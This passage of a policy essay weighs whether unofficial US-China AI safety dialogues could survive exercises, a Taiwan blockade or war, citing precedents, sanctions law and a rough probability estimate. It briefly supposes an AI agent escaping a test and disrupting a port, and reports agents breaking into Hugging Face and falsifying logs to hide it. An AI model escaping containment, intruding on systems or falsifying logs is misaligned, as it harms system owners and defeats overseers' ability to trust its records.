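Beijing could also stop Chinese scientists from travelling without announcing it. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* carried a Bloomberg report that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. The authorities chose them for their importance to the country, regardless of rank. New rules of 15 September allow exit bans on people whom officials think might endanger industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). By the end of that month, some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for a short holiday, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of further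 Bloomberg reporting.

The London dialogue took place in April, before these reports, so it does not show that its Chinese participants could make the same trip now. An official who wanted to stop them could leave their travel applications unanswered until the meeting was over, and the foreign hosts would struggle to tell a political decision from slow paperwork. Those who did travel would probably keep to positions their superiors had already cleared.

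American visas would matter less, since IDAIS has never met in the United States. But the Americans might stay away from a meeting in China. The U.S. State Department warns that Chinese exit bans can prevent visitors from leaving and that Americans of Chinese descent may face extra scrutiny. Many of the leading AI researchers in the United States come from China, so the warning applies to some of the people with the strongest personal ties to China.

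Washington would have little reason to rewrite its sanctions over an exercise, and telephones would still work. Employers would be more nervous. Suspicion was already high in November 2026, when, according to The Straits Times, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chip company Nvidia over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. An AI company might quietly ask its staff to skip a meeting, and a donor might delay a grant until media attention faded. The organisers would most likely postpone the next dialogue and hold video calls in the meantime.

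### A blockade lasting months

In a quarantine, China's coast guard would stop and inspect ships bound for Taiwan and call this law enforcement. In a blockade, its armed forces would close the ports, which international law treats as an act of war. Beijing could begin with inspections and tighten them gradually. A Taiwanese official quoted by Reuters thought the November exercise had rehearsed a blockade as well as wider operations in the Pacific.

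The Berlin blockade of 1948–49 lasted almost eleven months. In February 1949 the American diplomat Philip Jessup privately asked his Soviet counterpart at the United Nations, Jacob Malik, whether Stalin had deliberately left the dispute over Berlin's currency out of his published terms. A month later Malik replied that the omission was "not accidental", which led to the negotiations that ended the blockade. Governments in a long blockade may well want a deniable way to ask such questions. But Jessup and Malik were both officials, and a scientist could not have answered on Stalin's behalf.

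The United States would probably respond to a blockade with heavy sanctions, but these would not make it illegal to talk to Chinese scientists. Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president block dealings with foreigners in an emergency. The act does not let the president ban ordinary travel or personal communications that transfer nothing of value. The Berman Amendment of 1988 also bars the president from restricting "information or informational materials", such as books and articles. Unless Congress changed the law, an American professor could still telephone a colleague at Tsinghua and send published papers.

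These exemptions have gaps. The Treasury has long held that the exemption for informational materials does not cover work that does not yet exist. In 2003 it told the IEEE, an engineering society, that editing papers by Iranian authors required a licence. It reversed that ruling the next year and, after publishers had sued, issued a general licence for ordinary publishing. IDAIS participants write a new statement together at every dialogue, so their lawyers could doubt that the exemption covers it. An organiser who paid a fee to a scientist on a sanctions list might also break the law, even if talking to him was legal.

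Export controls are a separate problem. They restrict technical discussion more in closed meetings, where people speak more freely, than in public ones. The US Commerce Department does not control published information, or research that scientists would ordinarily publish. A conference talk counts as published if interested members of the public can attend. The public cannot attend a closed dialogue, so a participant who described an unpublished technique on the control list could need a licence.

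Chinese participants would have even less protection. China's counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers not only state secrets but also documents and data related to national security, and it lets officials decide which documents and data those are. During a blockade, a description of how a Chinese company tests its models might qualify.

A blockade would also make the dialogues look disloyal. In January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a Chinese-born engineer at MIT, over his dealings with China. Prosecutors dropped every charge a year later, but few researchers would want to risk a year of prosecution to attend a conference. Politicians might cite the Logan Act of 1799, which forbids private Americans from negotiating with foreign governments in a dispute with the United States. No court has convicted anyone under it, but a threat to use it could still frighten a university.

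Donors would face similar accusations. IDAIS does not name its donors, which matters little in quiet times, but during a blockade critics would ask whether the money came from China. Pugwash's trouble with Cyrus Eaton suggests that such questions could drive away the participants with the best government connections.

Communications would become less reliable and less private. Some of the undersea Pacific cables that serve China also land in Taiwan, so fighting or sabotage near the island could slow traffic between the two countries. China already blocks Signal and WhatsApp, which foreign scientists might prefer. Both governments would also have strong reasons to monitor anyone still calling the other side.

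War work would also draw researchers away from the dialogues. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. During a blockade the department would want far more help with cyber defence and intelligence, and the Chinese army would make similar demands on Chinese companies. A researcher who did this work would have secrets to protect and probably a security officer who objected to calls with foreign colleagues.

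Russia's experience after 2022 suggests that small meetings would survive. Large joint projects ended, while groups of about twenty people with some official tolerance kept meeting in places such as Istanbul. The AI dialogues are already about that size, but their Chinese members would need approval to leave the country.

### War between American and Chinese forces

American troops have fought those of the People's Republic of China in one war, in Korea from 1950 to 1953, during which the American government stopped Chinese scientists from leaving the United States. The best known was Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer at Caltech, who lost his security clearance in 1950 after officials accused him of having been a communist. When he tried to go home, the government kept him in the country under restrictions for five years. He left in 1955, after the two governments held talks in Geneva about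 returning each other's citizens, and went on to lead China's missile programme. In a new war, Washington as well as Beijing could again impose travel bans.

If Congress declared war, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 would make it illegal to send letters or electronic messages to people in enemy territory without a licence. But Congress last declared war in 1942, and the United States would more likely fight without a declaration, in which case the ban would not apply. Practical obstacles would still be enough to stop the dialogues. Flights would stop, cables might fail, visas would become worthless, and neither government would let its best AI researchers call their counterparts unsupervised. Donors and universities could hardly keep paying for the meetings.

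Old friendships would not necessarily help. In September 1941 the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who was working on Germany's uranium project, visited his former mentor Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen. They talked about atomic weapons, each with reason to wonder whether the other was speaking as a friend or for his country, and later gave incompatible accounts of what Heisenberg had said.

The Vietnam War offers a more hopeful precedent, because the United States and North Vietnam used scientists to carry messages in 1967. However, the messengers were French, and one was an old friend of Ho Chi Minh. In a war between the United States and China, a messenger would need to come from a neutral country and be trusted by both leaderships. None of the four IDAIS founders works in a country that would be sure to stay neutral.

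In the first days of fighting, a working hotline could do anything the scientists could do, and faster. The scientists might be more useful weeks or months later, once both governments were looking for a way to stop. By then their dialogue group would probably no longer exist, leaving a few individuals who still trusted each other.

### What favours survival and what threatens it

A dialogue of about 25 people needs few plane tickets and no laboratory. If travel becomes impossible, three or four members can still hold a video call. Their personal ties also have some value. Zhou Peiyuan's foreign friendships outlasted China's 25-year absence from Pugwash, though they produced no meetings for most of that time.

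Advocates of the dialogues rely most on the argument that AI threatens both countries. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements to this effect. In July 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", and Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI and chose the quotations to show that China is willing to accept them, so the memo is a poor guide to what Beijing would give up. China's leaders could sincerely fear losing control of AI and still care more about Taiwan.

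The argument is more convincing for the kind of accident Xiao warns about, in which a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack during a tense period. Suppose computers at a Shanghai port failed during a blockade because an American company's AI agent had escaped from a test. An American scientist could explain to a Chinese colleague how such an accident happens, and the colleague could tell an official who had never heard of one.

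It would be much harder to prove that this particular failure was an accident. A company would hold the evidence, and the American government would have a motive to lie. Even the company's records might be misleading. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A warning from a trusted scientist might persuade Beijing to wait a few hours before retaliating, which would be valuable, but it could not prove that the failure was an accident.

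Governments' need for deniable contact would also help the dialogues survive. Sarah Beran's account of 2022 suggests that Washington wanted a way to try out ideas while military talks were suspended. That need would grow in a blockade. But the governments would choose the messengers, and they might prefer retired generals or former ambassadors to computer scientists.

AI would also be harder to separate from the crisis than the subjects scientists discussed in earlier ones. In 1962, Pugwash's scientists could discuss seismometers without touching the quarrel over Cuba, but AI and its chips are part of the quarrel between the United States and China. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off the factories that supply the best chips. If a Chinese participant then asked how much computing power an American laboratory still had, the question could sound like espionage.

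The ties are also young. IDAIS is three years old and has no standing Chinese committee. CISAC and Chinese scientists had met formally only once when their talks lapsed after Tiananmen. IDAIS has met five times, but CISAC and its Soviet counterpart had the backing of national academies. And much of the information a government would want in an AI emergency belongs to companies, whose staff cannot disclose it without permission.

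The dialogues' most serious weakness is that Beijing controls who takes part, because goodwill among the scientists cannot overcome that. The dialogues would probably survive military exercises after a visit to Taiwan, but their chances of surviving a long blockade look worse than even.

### Would the official channel fail at the same time?

An unofficial channel is most useful when official ones have stopped, so its value depends on whether they would fail together. Suppose the official channel has a 30 per cent chance of failing in a crisis and the scientists' channel a 20 per cent chance. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in 6 per cent of crises, and the scientists can still talk in 80 per cent of the cases in which officials cannot. But if every decision that stops the scientists from talking also stops the officials, both channels fail in 20 per cent of crises, and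 the scientists can talk in only a third of the cases in which officials cannot.

The same authorities in Beijing permit both channels, which suggests that the two would fail together. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings, speaking at a discussion there in October 2026, stressed the need for a "green light from the top" in China. He was speaking of official talks, but Chinese scientists have also needed such permission. If approval of official talks encourages professors to meet foreigners, withdrawing it could frighten them off even without an order to stop.

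Beijing has usually suspended only the official talks when it wanted to punish Washington. It would probably do the same if it held military exercises after another high-level American visit to Taiwan, so the scientists could keep talking while the official talks were suspended. In a long blockade, Beijing's main concern might shift from sending a signal to protecting secrets and preventing defections, which would give it a reason to end the scientists' talks too.

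The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 may do little to change this. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Older hotlines have a poor record. Karson and Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that American calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the embassy bombing in 1999 and after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. The separate defence line requires 48 hours' notice of a call, and China left it unused during Pelosi's visit and when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

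China may have a reason for not answering. China-US Focus, which publishes Chinese and American views, has published the argument that Washington wants to manage crises after they begin, while China wants the Americans to stop causing them. The conflict research organisation Crisis Group also finds that the two governments have unequal interests in reducing risk. If a reliable hotline made it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China, Beijing might think silence would deter them better.

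Karson and Koh would put the incident channel in civilian agencies, because military talks are especially vulnerable to political quarrels. This would help less than they hope, since most of the talks that China suspended in 2022 were on civilian subjects. But the two governments agreed to resume the climate talks long before the military ones, so a civilian channel might recover sooner.

Karson and Koh would also leave openly hostile acts by governments to other channels. That makes the proposal easier to accept, but it would limit the channel in a Taiwan crisis, when each government would suspect the other of causing almost any serious cyber incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that the incident channel could stay useful in tense periods but that its durability depended on how it protected sensitive information. The durability of the scientists' dialogues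 also depends on how they protect such information.

### A rough estimate

The chance that a government uses a dialogue can be broken into steps. The scientists must stay in contact. If they do, people on both sides must still be able to reach their own decision-makers. If they can, a government must choose to send, receive or try out something through them. So:

chance of use = chance of contact × chance of access given contact × chance of use given access

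The inputs below are estimates, based on judgement, for a single dialogue like IDAIS in the first six months of a crisis. Each central figure has a plausible range beside it.

| Step | Exercises | Range | Blockade | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 85% | 70–95% | 40% | 20–60% |
| Access, given contact | 60% | 40–80% | 50% | 30–70% |
| Use, given access | 25% | 10–40% | 40% | 20–60% |
| All three steps | 13% | 3–30% | 8% | 1–25% |

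The figure for contact after exercises is high because IDAIS readily met again after each of the exercises since 2023. It is below 100 per cent because nobody has published when any AI dialogue met in the months after Pelosi's visit. The figure for access assumes a mix like that at Stowe in 1961, where some participants had excellent government connections and others had none. It would be higher if the Trump administration took more interest in such talks. The figure for use is low because, of the seven ruptures with China from 1960 to 2024, only the one in 2022 has produced a specific claim that a government used unofficial talks, and Beran is the only source for that claim.

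The precedents for contact during a blockade are mixed. Pugwash held a workshop three weeks after the invasion of Afghanistan. But CISAC and its Chinese partners did not meet for three years after October 1988, and Pugwash's 2023 roundtables with Russians came more than a year after the invasion of Ukraine. The estimate for access also draws on the Russian case, in which the people who kept talking were close to Moscow but found few listeners in Washington. The estimate for use is higher than for exercises because governments would need the contact more, as Washington did with Hanoi in 1967. It is still below half because they could also turn to diplomats, as they did over Berlin in 1949.

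The central estimates are close, at about 13 per cent for exercises and 8 per cent for a blockade. Contact is less than half as likely in a blockade as during exercises, but governments that still had access to a channel would be more inclined to use it. The ranges overlap too much for the difference between the two estimates to be meaningful.

When only one input varies, the result for exercises ranges from about 11 to 14 per cent across the full range of contact, but from 5 to 20 per cent across the full range of use. In a mild crisis, the dialogues' influence therefore depends more on whether any official wants to hear from the organisers than on whether the participants can meet. In a blockade, varying either contact or use moves the result between 4 and 12 per cent, so permission to meet matters as much as official interest.

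The estimate covers only use. The chance that a message also changed a government's decision must be lower, but there are too few proven cases to estimate it even roughly.

### What the organisers could prepare

Getting permission in advance would help most, because no other measure works if Beijing refuses. The organisers could ask both governments to state that small technical meetings on AI safety will continue even if they suspend other contacts. Both sides set partial precedents during the Cold War. The NAS exempted CISAC from its moratorium in 1980, and the Soviet Party leadership approved the same talks that December. Rotblat said that both governments quickly approved his emergency meeting in 1962, though he had to ask in the middle of the crisis.

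A promise from both governments to let the dialogues continue during a crisis would make them somewhat less independent, since officials who grant permission will want a say over the participants and the subjects. Either government can also break the promise, and the official who made it may be out of office when the crisis comes. A private understanding might last longer than a public one, because Beijing could keep to it without seeming to reward Washington.

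Agreed emergency contacts would be easier to set up. Each dialogue could name two or three people on each side, with deputies, and each of them could find out now which official in their own government they would call. A Lawfare article arguing for an AI hotline cites the IDAIS statement from Beijing, and Xiao wants government agencies to begin with designated contacts. For scientists, the best precedent is Rotblat's list of telephone numbers. But a contact may not have permission to answer, as the unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001 show. The lists also go out of date, so someone has to check them every few months.

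Meeting in a third country solves the visa problem. In the 1960s Pugwash moved its conferences to places East Germans could reach, and after 2022 it met Russians in Istanbul. An organiser could ask a university in Singapore or Switzerland to keep a room and a visa procedure ready. That would take some staff time and money, and either side might put pressure on the host.

However, a neutral city does not help a Chinese scientist who cannot get permission to leave China. Beijing might also consider some third countries unsafe. When Chinese officials advised AI experts to avoid the United States, one of their fears was that executives might be detained as bargaining chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The Wall Street Journal, which reported the advice, compared this to the detention of a Huawei executive in Canada at Washington's request. Britain, Italy and Singapore, which have all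 hosted meetings of AI safety scientists, have extradition treaties with the United States.

A dialogue with a narrow agenda would be easier to permit. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue that official dialogues between the two countries last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Their model is the agreement under which the two navies met in Shanghai in November 2026. For scientists, the nearest example is the nuclear glossary that CISAC and its Chinese partners published in 2008. An agreed list of terms for AI incidents in both languages would reduce the risk of a misunderstanding like the one over inspections in 1962. But it would leave out the subjects that would matter most in a Taiwan crisis, such as military AI and cyberattacks by governments. A narrow agenda also would not guarantee that meetings continued,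 since China cancelled those under the navies' agreement, among other talks, in 2022.

Running the dialogues through several independent groups would protect against the loss of any one. In the 1980s the NAS suspended its workshops, but Pugwash, CISAC and the Federation of American Scientists carried on. The private group that put seismometers in Kazakhstan succeeded through the Soviet academy after the Foreign Ministry turned it down. More groups would also need more money and more of the few people who are good at this work, and they may give a government conflicting messages.

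The dialogues also share a weakness, which is that a single decision in Beijing could block them all. Using the blockade figures, if four dialogues each had an independent 8 per cent chance of use, the chance that a government used at least one would be 28 per cent. If one decision in Beijing allowed or forbade contact for all four, that chance would fall to 24 per cent, and adding more groups could not raise it above 40 per cent, the chance that Beijing allows contact at all. The true figure would be lower still, because the groups rely on some of the same scientists, especially Yoshua Bengio.

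The last preparation is a secure means of communication that people have already practised using. Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times after 1963, according to War on the Rocks. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank that is developing a crisis communications system called CATALINK. Scientists could not afford anything like a government hotline, and an encrypted private link to foreigners might get a Chinese participant arrested.

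Participants would do better to assume that both governments are listening and concentrate on proving who is speaking. AI can now imitate a person's voice well enough to fool a colleague, so a call from a familiar professor during a blockade might be fake. Participants could agree on a few questions and answers in person and test them in ordinary calls. Crisis Group has suggested that the two governments hold joint crisis simulations. The dialogues could run a small one of their own each year, in which someone reports an imaginary AI accident and the others try to get word to their capitals. This would take an afternoon and show how many participants know whom to call.
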